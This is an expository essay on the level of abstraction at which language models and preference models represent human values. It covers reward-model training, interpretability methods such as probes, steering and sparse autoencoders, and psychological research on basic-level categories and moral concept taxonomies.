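# At what level of abstraction do learned models represent human values?

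## Levels of abstraction, values and preference models

A level of abstraction is a concept's position in a hierarchy of kinds, from the most inclusive to the least. "Animal" is above "dog", and "dog" is above "beagle", though all three can describe the same creature. Psychologists have long known that people name, recognise and learn things most readily at a middle level, such as "dog". We can similarly ask which level people use most readily for values, and which level computer systems use when they pick up something like values from human text and judgements. The relevant systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and preference models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers while they train it.

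A value concept is any concept, such as fairness or cruelty, that people use to judge acts, persons or outcomes as better or worse. Value concepts also form ladders. A used-car seller who tells a buyer that the gearbox is failing is being honest, and honesty is one way of being good. "Being good" is the superordinate rung, "honesty" the middle one and "telling a buyer about a known fault" the subordinate one.

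Calling honesty the "middle" level describes its position and does not by itself imply that people or models favour it over the levels above and below. The number of levels is not fixed either, since "honesty in trade" could be added between the lower two. *Beyond concreteness* (Bolognesi, 2025), a paper on how people process words, argues that a fine-grained scale would serve better than the usual division into three. Experiments that use three levels call for similar caution, because which level falls in the middle depends partly on which levels the experimenter chose.

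### Inclusiveness, concreteness and depth

"Level" here always means inclusiveness, or how much a concept covers. In *On abstraction*, Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020) estimated how specific a noun is using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree of kinds. They counted the noun's distance from the top of the tree and from the tips of its branches. Specificity in this sense is relative, so "table" is specific compared with "furniture" but general compared with "kitchen table".

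Many writers also call a word abstract when nobody can see or touch what it stands for, but this is a matter of concreteness, which is different from generality. "Furniture" is general but fairly concrete. "Restorative justice", one of Bolognesi's examples, is narrower than "justice" but no easier to see or touch. Bolognesi and colleagues compared the two properties across more than 13,000 nouns, using people's ratings for concreteness, and found only a moderate correlation.

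The honesty ladder does not separate how narrow a concept is from how easy it is to picture. Its bottom rung is narrower than "honesty", but it also describes a scene that one can picture, with a buyer and a car. If a model handled that rung unusually well, the cause might be the narrowness of the concept or the vividness of the wording. A phrase such as "intellectual honesty" helps to separate the two, since it is narrower than "honesty" and just as hard to picture. Until recently, experimenters had little occasion to make this distinction. Lamarra, Villani and Bolognesi (2025) observe in *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task* that most research on taxonomic levels has dealt with animals, vehicles and other objects, and has passed over the levels of abstract concepts.

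In machine learning, "level" can also mean depth. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, and engineers often call what the later layers compute "high-level". But depth marks a stage of processing, which need not match how abstract a concept is. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for examining and altering language models from the inside, describes a study of multilingual models in which the early layers dealt with the surface form of the input, the middle layers with its meaning and the last layers with the wording of the output. "Animal", "dog" and "beagle" are all meanings, and nothing in the network's design requires the broader concept to appear in a later layer than the narrower one. A claim that it does needs experimental evidence.

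### Kinds and means

Hierarchies also differ in the relation that connects their levels. In WordNet, this relation is "is a", as in "a dog is a mammal". It holds in only one direction and carries across multiple levels, and the narrower kind inherits the properties of the broader one. Honesty is related to goodness in roughly this way.

Honesty also serves trust, because people tend to believe those who have told them the truth before. But honesty is a means to trust, not a kind of trust in the way that a beagle is a kind of dog, so it can occur without producing trust. The seller who admits the gearbox problem is honest but may lose the buyer's trust altogether. This difference matters when designing tests. A rater who has to pick the response that would build more trust is judging consequences, which is not a more general version of judging which response is more honest. If a model represents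 honesty and trust in similar ways, it may only have learned that the two tend to occur together.

Values fit a strict taxonomy less well than dogs do. A truthful remark can be cruel, and many people would then not call it good. Telling the buyer about the gearbox is both honest and fair, so it falls under at least two mid-level values. The hierarchy still holds in a weaker sense, because honesty counts toward goodness, other things being equal. That is enough to compare levels, but the results may be noisier than they would be for animals.

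### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model is good at continuing text and little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with a pretrained model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and then drifted into stray web-page text. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

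Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more selective set of data. In its simplest form, developers show the model good answers to questions and keep adjusting its weights to predict the next token. They can also train on judgements about whole answers. Values enter most directly here, because a person can judge one answer better than another without describing what a good answer looks like. In Lambert's outline of the standard recipe, developers first fine-tune a model to follow instructions, then collect human judgements and train a preference model on them, and finally use reinforcement learning. In this last step, the language model produces answers, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

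### How comparisons become a score

A preference model, which most papers call a reward model, is usually a language model with a different final layer. Developers replace the layer that produces probabilities for the next token with a small component that produces a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes. They then train the model on comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Some projects let raters record how strong their preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain choice before training.

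The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the car seller tells a chatbot about the gearbox fault and asks it to write an advertisement. Response A includes the fault and response B leaves it out. If the model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the rater picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. This loss is about 0.31 if the rater picks A and about 1.31 if the rater picks B, and the correction to the weights is larger in the second case. Either correction raises the score of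 the chosen response relative to the other.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same 0.73, and adding any amount that depends only on the prompt would not change the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the training of a preference model as logistic regression on score differences and advises against reading the raw score as an absolute amount of anything. Scores are therefore safe to compare only between responses to the same prompt. A higher score on a prompt about used cars than on one about medical advice, for example, does not show that the model rates honesty in trade above honesty in medicine.

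A comparison also doesn't record why the rater chose one answer over the other. The rater may have picked A because it discloses a fault in a car, because it is honest, because it is the more decent thing to write, or because it is longer and looks more thorough. Many comparisons together can rule out some of these reasons, but they may still leave several that differ only in their level of abstraction. Correcting the model on this comparison changes weights that the network also uses for every other prompt. Depending on what the network has already learned to treat as alike, the correction may change the scores of answers about cars, of honest answers generally, or of good answers of every sort.

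### Finding a concept inside a model

Researchers study what a network treats as similar by looking at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads a text. Much of this work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across them. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence for this assumption. A value direction is one that tracks a value concept, or that shifts the model's behaviour toward the concept when added to the activations.

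A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept out of a model's activations. The researcher runs, for instance, several hundred honest statements and as many dishonest ones through the model, records the activations at some layer, and fits a simple, usually linear, function that separates the two groups. If the function also separates statements it was not fitted on, the activations contain information about honesty. However, Zhang and colleagues stress in their survey that a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the model's behaviour, and that sometimes the probe has learned the task itself. Comparing levels of abstraction also requires comparable examples for each concept, such as "good" and "honest", because otherwise the probe with the easier examples will perform better.

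In steering, the researcher changes the model's activations and observes how its behaviour changes. A common method uses one set of prompts that elicit honest behaviour and another that elicit dishonest behaviour. The researcher subtracts the average activation $\mu^-$ of the second set from the average $\mu^+$ of the first to get a vector $v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. While the model writes, the researcher replaces each activation $x$ at the chosen layer with $x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model then mentions faults it would otherwise have left out, the direction has a causal effect, which a probe can't establish. But $v$ contains everything that differed between the two sets of prompts. If the honest prompts were also more polite, steering may make the model polite. Similarly, a vector built from sales talk may represent honesty or only sales talk about faults, so the researcher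 has to test it on quite different material before calling it a general value.

With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher doesn't need to choose the concept in advance. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, usually by minimising $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$, where $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, $a$ the list of feature strengths and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation, because networks seem to represent more concepts in their activations than they have neurons. After training, a person or another model inspects the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues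 (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a sparse autoencoder into a preference model, so that the score became a weighted sum of features and each feature's contribution could be seen.

Counting an autoencoder's features at each level of abstraction is an unreliable way to find the level at which a model represents values, because the autoencoder itself affects the counts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* lists "feature absorption", an interference between broad features and specific ones, among the method's known faults. The researcher also chooses how many features the autoencoder has. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a network's ordinary neurons can give as sparse a description as an autoencoder's features do, so the features are not necessarily the units in which the model works.

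### The two questions

With these terms in place, one can put the questions precisely.

1. Is one level privileged? A level is privileged if models do better at it than at the levels above and below on measurable tests, such as naming, learning from few examples or drawing inferences, after the experimenter has allowed for the size of the categories and the frequency of the words.
2. Does feedback at one level spread to others? It spreads upward if training on specific cases changes behaviour across a broader category, and downward if feedback or an instruction stated as a general value changes behaviour in specific cases.

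The first question needs controls because "good" is a far more common word than "honesty" and covers far more acts, so a model could do well with it for those reasons alone. For the second question, if a model trained on disclosures about gearboxes also discloses a leaking roof, that isn't enough to show upward spread, because the two cases are so similar. It would be better evidence if the model stopped inventing references in an essay.

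Knowing the level of abstraction at which a model represents a value does not tell us how its training will generalize, or vice versa. A model might have a clear and usable direction for honesty, yet training it on car sales might change only what it says about cars. Another might have no favoured level and still generalize from one case to another because the cases are similar. The two could plausibly be linked: if a network already groups honest acts together, correcting one could easily affect the rest. Testing this hypothesis requires evidence from training as well as from probes.

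Developers have to choose a level in any case. They can ask raters which response is better, which is more honest, or which one mentions the fault. The broadest question lets raters apply their own standards. Raters will probably agree most on the narrowest question, but it covers very little behaviour. If feedback on narrow questions generalises to broader values, a modest number of narrow comparisons might teach a model honesty in general, though any mistake in them would generalise just as widely. If it does not, developers must collect cases from every area where they want honest behaviour, and Lambert puts the price of even a small contract for such data at about half a million dollars.

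Developers face the same choice between general values and specific rules when they write a specification, a document that sets out the values and rules they intend for a model, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. "Be honest" is short, but it leaves the model to judge whether to disclose the gearbox fault. A rule about disclosing known faults decides that case but doesn't cover invented references. How much of each to write depends on how far models extend a general value to cases the specification doesn't list.

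## The basic level in human categorization

The idea of a privileged level comes from research on how people sort everyday objects. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that properties come in clusters. For example, a creature with feathers is more likely to have wings than a creature with fur. They were arguing against a view then common in psychology and anthropology, that the world is a continuum which each culture divides in its own way. Some divisions follow the clusters better than others, and the researchers expected one level in each taxonomy to follow them best. They called it the basic level and tested the idea in twelve experiments.

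Most of the experiments drew on nine taxonomies: musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles, trees, fish and birds. Each had one superordinate name, three names at the middle level and six subordinate names, for a total of 90. For example, "furniture" included "chair", "table" and "lamp", and "chair" included "kitchen chair" and "living room chair".

### Attributes, movements and shapes

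In the first experiment, 200 students listed attributes of named things, with twenty students assigned to each name. The researchers kept an attribute if at least six of the twenty listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. In the second, another 200 students described the body movements they would make when using each object. A movement counted as shared if at least four students put it at the same point in the same sequence, such as bending the knees between turning one's back to a chair and touching the seat. The table gives the average number of shared attributes and movements for the six taxonomies of artefacts and fruit.

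| Taxonomy | Attributes: superordinate | Attributes: middle | Attributes: subordinate | Movements: superordinate | Movements: middle | Movements: subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Tools | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
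| Vehicles | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

The judges left no attributes that were true of furniture in general, whereas chairs have legs, a seat and a back, and people sit on them. The lists hardly grew below the middle level. Vehicles were a partial exception, since subordinates such as sports cars and city buses added about five attributes, but the step from "vehicle" to "car" or "bus" added more than ten. The few attributes people listed for superordinates were mostly general functions, and those they added for subordinates were nearly all adjectives.

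For trees, fish and birds, Rosch and colleagues had expected the basic level to be the genus, such as oak or maple, because the anthropologist Brent Berlin had found that plant names in many languages centre on it. But "bird" already had 14 attributes, compared with 16 at the level of "sparrow" and "eagle" and 16.5 for kinds of sparrow and eagle. For these students the basic level was evidently one step higher, at "tree" and "bird". The researchers made this adjustment after seeing the data, which would be a weak defence by itself, but the movement descriptions and the later sign language experiment showed the same shift. They suspected that their city-dwelling students did not know what distinguishes a maple from a birch.

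Lists of attributes might reflect how people store words more than what the things themselves are like. To check this, two people each found twenty actual chairs, twenty apples and so on, and described what they saw. Their descriptions contained every attribute on the corrected lists, and few others.

The researchers also compared shapes, which don't depend on people's descriptions. They traced the outlines of 64 pictures, four for each of 16 kinds such as cats, cars and shirts, scaled them to the same size, and measured how far they overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, outlines of the same kind, such as two shirts, overlapped more than outlines of different kinds in the same superordinate category. Narrowing the comparison to a subordinate kind raised the overlap again, but by much less. The researchers then averaged pairs of outlines and asked students to identify the results. Students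 correctly named 25 of 32 averages made from two outlines of the same middle-level kind. For averages of two different kinds, such as a chair and a table, they chose the right superordinate category for 11 of 32, and did no better than chance when they could recognise neither original object.

### Speed, names and children

In the earlier experiments, the subordinate level had usually done about as well as the basic level, but it did worse in a verification task. In this task, 45 students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Correct matches took 535 milliseconds for basic names such as "chair", 591 for superordinate names such as "furniture" and 659 for subordinate names such as "kitchen chair". Rosch and colleagues concluded that people first recognise an object at the basic level, then infer the superordinate from it or look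 for the extra details that a subordinate requires. In two other tasks, spotting a picture behind a mask and judging whether two pictures were identical, hearing "chair" beforehand helped and hearing "furniture" did not, but "kitchen chair" helped about as much as "chair".

Naming produced the most one-sided result. Students wrote names under pictures, and 1,595 of their 1,618 answers were at the basic level. One group saw all 54 pictures together, so that only a subordinate name could tell each picture from the rest, but they still wrote basic-level names such as "chair". Students from the same population could match most of the pictures to their subordinate names and made no errors with the superordinate ones, so ignorance of those names does not explain the result. Word frequency does not explain it either, because the superordinate was the more common word in English in nine of fifteen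 comparisons, yet almost nobody used it.

A similar preference appears in the early speech of Sarah, a closely recorded child whose first nouns in these taxonomies were almost all basic-level names. American Sign Language, used by people who live among the same objects as English speakers, had consistent signs for 90 per cent of the middle-level artefacts and fruits, but for only 33 per cent of the superordinates and 8 per cent of the subordinates. The sign language study had only four informants and was presented as speculative.

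The researchers showed sets of three pictures to children who could not yet explain their choices and asked which two were the same kind of thing. Three-year-olds correctly paired two cats, or two cars, 99 per cent of the time. When the pair shared only a superordinate category, as a cat and a dog do, they were correct 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Four-year-olds paired these correctly 96 per cent of the time. But the third picture always came from the other superordinate category, so a child who saw two cats and a car could succeed by knowing only that cats are animals and cars are not. The task shows that very similar things are easy to pair. The experiment included no sets such as two cats and a dog, which would have better tested whether children separate cats from dogs. It also included no subordinate kinds.

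### Why cue validity fails

Rosch and colleagues proposed cue validity to explain why the basic level does best on so many tests. The cue validity of a feature $f$ for a category $c$ is $P(c \mid f)$, the probability that a thing belongs to the category given that it has the feature. They added these probabilities over all the features of a category and predicted that the total would be highest at the basic level, because members of a superordinate category have few features in common and subordinate categories share most of their features with their neighbours.

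The sum does not behave this way, because every bird is an animal, so a winged thing is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird. The same holds for every other feature, so the most inclusive category always scores at least as high as any category within it, as the psychologist Gregory Murphy pointed out in 1982. Rosch and her co-authors had seen this problem and replied in a footnote that they meant a psychological quantity that ignores how common each category is, as most people do. That may be a fair description of people, but it does not yet give a way to calculate the quantity.

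Reversing the conditional probability produces the opposite bias. Category validity, $P(f \mid c)$, is the probability that a member of the category has the feature. A robin is more likely to fly than a bird chosen at random, and narrow categories generally have less variety, so this measure tends to be highest at the bottom of the hierarchy. A basic category presumably has to score reasonably well on both measures. In 1983 Gregory Jones suggested multiplying the two probabilities. The product can be highest for a middle category, but this doesn't explain why the probabilities should be multiplied rather than combined in some other way.

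### Category utility

*Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) starts from the idea that categories are useful for predicting the features of things. Suppose someone has to guess whether an unseen object has feature $f$. In experiments of this sort, people tend to match their guesses to the frequencies they have seen, so they say "yes" six times in ten if six objects in ten have the feature. Such a person guesses "yes" with probability $P(f)$, and the object has the feature with probability $P(f)$, so the chance of correctly guessing that the feature is present is $P(f)^2$. If the person learns that the object belongs to category $c$, the chance becomes $P(f \mid c)^2$. The category's contribution is the difference between these two chances, multiplied by $P(c)$, the probability that an object belongs to the category.

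Their example is the tabloid newspaper. All tabloids use black ink, but so do all other newspapers, so knowing that a newspaper is a tabloid doesn't help predict the color of its ink. Ninety per cent of tabloids have a picture on the cover, compared with 60 per cent of newspapers in general. If a third of newspapers are tabloids, the category's utility is about $0.33 \times (0.9^2 - 0.6^2)$, or 0.15.

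To compare levels, one averages over the $n$ categories into which a level divides the objects:

$$CU = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} P(c)\sum_{f}\left[P(f \mid c)^2 - P(f)^2\right].$$

A small example shows how the middle level can score highest. Eight equally common objects are divided into two groups of four, and each group is divided into two pairs. All four objects in the first group share one feature that the second group lacks. The two objects in each pair share three features that no other object has, and each object has one feature of its own, which gives 21 features in all. With no categories, the sum of $P(f)^2$ is $\tfrac14$ for the group feature, $12 \times \tfrac1{16}$ for the pair features and $8 \times \tfrac1{64}$ for the object features, or 1.125 in total.

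Now suppose we know which pair an object belongs to. For a pair in the first group, the group feature and three pair features are certain, and each of the two objects' own features has a probability of one half, so the sum of squares is $4 + 2 \times \tfrac14 = 4.5$. A pair in the second group lacks the group feature, so its sum is 3.5. The average is 4, which is a gain of 2.875 over 1.125, and dividing by four categories gives 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.56 for the two groups and 0.42 for the eight single objects. Total cue validity, by contrast, is 21 for the whole collection treated as one category, and averages 10.5 for groups, 5.25 for pairs and about 2.6 for objects.

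The result depends on where the features are, as the following variations show.

| Features of first group | Features of each pair | Features of each object | Groups | Pairs | Single objects |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.56 | **0.72** | 0.42 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | **0.94** | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.81 | 1.09 | **1.11** |
| 1 | 3 | 21 | 1.81 | 2.59 | **2.61** |

Adding three more features to the first group is enough to give the groups the highest score. Single objects would need 21 features each to come first if the pairs keep their three, because dividing by $n$ penalizes each additional category. Without that division, the gains in the original example would be 1.125 for the groups, 2.875 for the pairs and 3.375 for single objects. The finest division would win because knowing exactly which object one has can never make prediction worse. The example counts only the features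 that are present, but counting absent features as well would double every score and leave the order unchanged.

### Does the measure predict what people do?

Tversky and Hemenway's *Objects, parts, and categories* had printed the 1976 study's corrected attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. Corter and Gluck used these lists to calculate the utility of each category. All nine middle-level categories scored higher than the categories above and below them. For fruit, the average utility was 1.13 at the level of "apple" and 0.69 at that of "Macintosh apple". Jones's product, by contrast, was highest for the superordinate category in seven of the nine cases.

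The nine-out-of-nine result is less impressive than it sounds because the calculation for fruit included only fruit. Learning that something is a fruit then adds no information, so the superordinates scored exactly zero. When Corter and Gluck added an imaginary second superordinate that shared no features with the first, the middle level scored highest in only five cases, and "fruit" scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". That comparison probably favoured the superordinates too much, since the real neighbours of fruit are also sweet or edible. When the two superordinates shared two features, "apple" and "peach" again scored higher than "fruit". The measure can therefore identify the right basic level, but the level it picks depends on what else is in the population, and the 1976 lists do not settle what that should be.

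Experiments with invented categories avoid this problem, because the experimenter knows the whole population. They also remove any advantage that basic-level words might have from being short, common or learned early. Murphy and Smith taught people names for 16 drawings of fictitious tools, arranged in three levels. People verified middle-level names fastest, at 678 milliseconds, against 723 for the bottom level and 879 for the top. Category utility was also highest for the middle level. Hoffmann and Ziessler built three hierarchies out of simple drawings, with the shared features placed at a different level in each. People did best with the top level in one hierarchy, the middle in another and the bottom in the last. In two of the hierarchies, category utility was highest at the level where people did best. In the other, it was tied between the top and middle levels.

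This is the best evidence that the arrangement of features can produce a basic level by itself, but it does not show that only features matter with real objects. Corter and Gluck themselves call it naive to expect any such measure to predict how easily people learn categories in every situation. Their formula gives every feature the same weight, though some are far more noticeable than others, and it does not directly account for correlations between features, which people are sensitive to. Murphy and Medin raised a deeper objection, that people's theories about the world help decide what counts as a feature. Corter and Gluck reply that people also learn categories of meaningless drawings, which they have no theories about. This shows that theories are not always necessary, but someone still has to choose the features before applying the formula.

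### Experts, penguins and familiar faces

If the basic level depends on the features a person knows, it should change with knowledge. Rosch and her colleagues saw some evidence of this in one participant, a former aircraft mechanic, who listed many more attributes of aeroplanes than the others did and pictured them from underneath, engines first. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested the effect systematically with dog experts and birdwatchers, all with at least ten years of experience and most with more than twenty. No one was an expert on both animals, so each group could serve as novices in the other's field.

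Outside their field, the experts listed many more new attributes at the basic level ("dog" or "bird") than at the subordinate level (particular breeds or species). Within their field, they listed almost as many at the subordinate level as at the basic one. They also used more specific names within their field. Birdwatchers called a bird by its species 74 per cent of the time, and dog experts named the breed 40 per cent of the time. For pictures outside their field, the two groups together used subordinate names only 21 per cent of the time. Birdwatchers probably used specific names more often than dog experts because birdwatching is mostly quick identification, while a dog expert may spend years training or breeding one or two breeds.

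In a verification task, expertise closed the gap in speed between specific categories and basic ones without clearly reversing it. Birdwatchers took 635 milliseconds to confirm a species and 616 to confirm "bird", but 731 for a breed of dog and 638 for "dog". Dog experts took 608 milliseconds for a breed and 630 for "dog", but 824 for a species of bird and 737 for "bird". Category utility would predict roughly this. In the example above, giving each object five features instead of one raises its score from 59 to 79 per cent of the pairs' score, and complete parity takes far more knowledge.

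Tanaka and Taylor described their result as easier access to the subordinate level, rather than a downward shift of the basic level. "Basic level" has two meanings, which pick out the same level for novices but not for experts. If it means the level that people find easiest to use, experts had something like two basic levels. Tanaka and Taylor preferred the other meaning, the most inclusive level at which things look alike and people handle them alike. By that definition, "dog" remains basic even for dog breeders.

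Unusual members of a category have a similar effect even on people without expertise. Tanaka and Taylor describe an experiment by Murphy and Brownell in which people confirmed that a picture showed a penguin faster than that it showed a bird. Murphy and Brownell explained this by differentiation, which combines how much a category tells people about its members with how different it is from neighbouring categories. "Robin" is informative but not distinctive, because robins look much like other small birds, while "penguin" is both. Experts know what sets robins apart, so "robin" is more distinctive for them. D'Lauro et al. (2008) extend the explanation to faces, on which nearly everybody is an expert. People recognise a familiar face as Tom Cruise as quickly as they recognise it as human.

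The basic level also differs between communities. Tanaka and Taylor cite studies of the Tzeltal Maya, a farming people in Mexico, who identify plants at the level of "oak" where the Berkeley students said "tree". Tzeltal children also learn the narrower names first. These findings fit Berlin's original prediction about plant names and suggest that the students were the exception.

### When broad distinctions come first

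Unlike the cases so far, research on infants favours broader categories. Mandler, a developmental psychologist, acted out simple events with small models of animals and vehicles, then let infants imitate them to study how they generalise. Mandler and colleagues also let infants examine a series of objects from one category, then measured how closely they inspected an object from another. Mandler concluded from the results that infants' first concepts are global, closer to "animal" than to "dog". *Separating the sheep from the goats* (1991), a set of experiments in which children handled objects freely, found that 18-month-olds separated animals from vehicles but did not yet clearly separate the basic-level kinds within each group.

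Shutts and Spelke (2004), in *Straddling the Perception-Concept Boundary*, set out Mandler's reasons for thinking that the infants were not responding merely to appearance. Infants group toy bears with toy seagulls, which look quite different, and separate toy seagulls from toy aeroplanes, which look rather alike. Shutts and Spelke also report a long dispute over what kind of similarity the infants had noticed. Studies that measure how long infants look at pictures have found much finer distinctions at an early age. These findings conflict with Mandler's only if telling cats from dogs by sight is the same as having a concept of each. Mandler holds that it is not, and that it is the concept that guides an infant's inferences about what animals do. On either view, the three-year-olds who paired cats easily in 1976 do not show that basic-level concepts develop first.

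Adults can also lose the basic-level advantage if they have too little time. In *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, Rogers, Watling and colleagues (2005) made people answer by a deadline. As the deadline became shorter, the advantage of "bird" over "animal" disappeared and then reversed. Patients with severe semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and things, also do worse with basic-level categories than with general ones.

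This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people first recognise a bird and then infer that it is an animal. If they had to recognise "bird" first, stopping the process early could not make them better at recognising "animal" than "bird". The ordinary effect still exists, and Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, reproduced it with pictures before examining its exceptions. They explain both the effect and the exceptions with a single network of learned associations, without a separate first step for basic categories. Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, responded with an account based on simplicity, the idea that people prefer the grouping that gives the shortest description of how things resemble one another. Under either account, the basic level can be the most useful one without being the first that the mind reaches.

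Brain imaging gives similarly mixed results. Iordan, Greene and colleagues (2015) compared how well patterns of activity in the visual cortex distinguished objects at each level. In early visual areas, the subordinate level came out best, largely because objects of the same narrow kind share simple visual features. Its lead over the basic level shrank in later areas, and which level came out best depended on where in the brain activity was measured.

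### What "privileged" can mean

Human categorization does have a basic level. Adults who know an ordinary amount about chairs and have time to look at one will call it a chair, with a regularity that is rare in psychology. But the claim that the basic level is privileged is incomplete unless it specifies the test, the learner and the environment. Naming, rapid detection and infants' inferences can favour different levels. The level also depends on expertise, so a birdwatcher and a dog breeder differ over the same robin. The environment includes the available alternatives, and "fruit" can gain or lose its lead when the rest of the population changes.

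The wrong answers in an experiment are also part of the environment in this sense. In the 1976 verification task, a false name always came from another superordinate category, so a student who heard "Delicious apple" might see a chair. Tanaka and Taylor warn that such easy contrasts can speed up subordinate judgements, while very similar ones, such as a retriever and a setter, can slow them down. They chose false names from the same level as the true ones, and pictures that were not too alike. An experimenter who compares levels without controlling how similar the alternatives are may measure the difficulty of the alternatives instead of the strength of the category.

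Which level is basic depends on the features, the population and the task. Hoffmann and Ziessler, for example, could change the basic level by redrawing their figures. Once those conditions are fixed, which level is basic is a matter of fact, but the dependence on them limits how far a result generalizes. Rosch and colleagues restricted their claims to concrete objects and gave "causality" and "democracy" as examples of categories for which shape and movement are no guide. The same is true of honesty. Rosch and colleagues' more general principle, that categories form where members share many attributes with one another and few with their neighbours, could apply to values, but researchers would first have to find out what attributes a value has.

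## Whether human value concepts have a basic level

For values to have a basic level, as chairs and dogs do, value concepts must form a hierarchy with identifiable levels, and people must do better at one of those levels than at the others on tests like those of Rosch and colleagues. Psychologists have studied the organisation of values at length, but they have paid much less attention to how readily people use value concepts of different breadth.

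### A tree of moral violations

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others have developed since 2004, holds that certain patterns of behaviour prompt quick approval or disapproval, and that cultures build their virtues on these intuitions. It began with four "foundations": care, fairness, authority and purity. Haidt and colleagues later added loyalty, and then liberty, which has less supporting evidence. They call care and fairness "individualizing" because these protect individuals' rights and welfare, and liberty belongs in the same category. They call loyalty, authority and purity "binding" because these limit people's freedom and give them roles in a group.

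This looks like a hierarchy with two superordinate categories, but the theory is about how morality evolved and what it does for groups. People's own concepts might be arranged differently. In *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, Landy and Bartels (2017) tested this with a method from research on inductive reasoning. People who learn that robins use serotonin as a neurotransmitter usually think sparrows are more likely to use it than geese are, because robins and sparrows are closer together in most people's taxonomy of birds. Landy and Bartels applied the method to wrongdoing, asking, for example, how likely someone who pushes ahead of another person in a long queue is to drive past an injured man on an empty road. A high answer suggests that people see fairness and care as closely related.

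The materials were seven violations of each of the six foundations, seven breaches of etiquette and seven acts with no moral content, such as parasailing. People might simply expect very bad acts from anyone who has already done something very bad, so Landy and Bartels used preliminary studies with 1,267 participants to choose acts so that every foundation had an average wrongness of about 5.2 on a nine-point scale. In the main study, 372 Americans recruited online each gave 64 likelihoods, one for every ordered pair of the eight categories. Their answers agreed closely enough to suggest a shared view of how violations go together. The table shows averages calculated from the published figures, with the two directions of each pair combined.

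| Pair of violations | Average likelihood |
|---|---:|
| Same foundation (care, fairness, authority or loyalty) | 63% |
| Two different foundations among those four | 54.5% |
| One of those four, and liberty | 42.5% |
| One of those four, and purity | 36% |

A cluster analysis, which repeatedly joins the categories that are closest together, put care, fairness, authority, loyalty and etiquette in one group. Liberty and purity stayed apart from this group and from each other. Landy and Bartels provisionally named the large group "propriety", because most of its rules are explicit, concern social behaviour and are taught early in life. Their tree therefore has three superordinate categories: propriety, purity and liberty. Propriety combines the individualizing foundations, care and fairness, with two of the binding foundations, authority and loyalty.

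They then compared this tree with one based on Moral Foundations Theory, using cases where the two disagree. Suppose an employee has violated authority by sending colleagues an email calling the company president an idiot. The derived tree predicts that the employee is more likely to push into a queue than to look at deviant pornography, because it groups authority with fairness. The other tree predicts the reverse, because it groups authority with purity as binding foundations. In one experiment with 100 people, 74 per cent of choices agreed with the derived tree. In another, also with 100 people, participants saw two prior acts and chose which made a third more likely, and 61 per cent of choices agreed with the derived tree.

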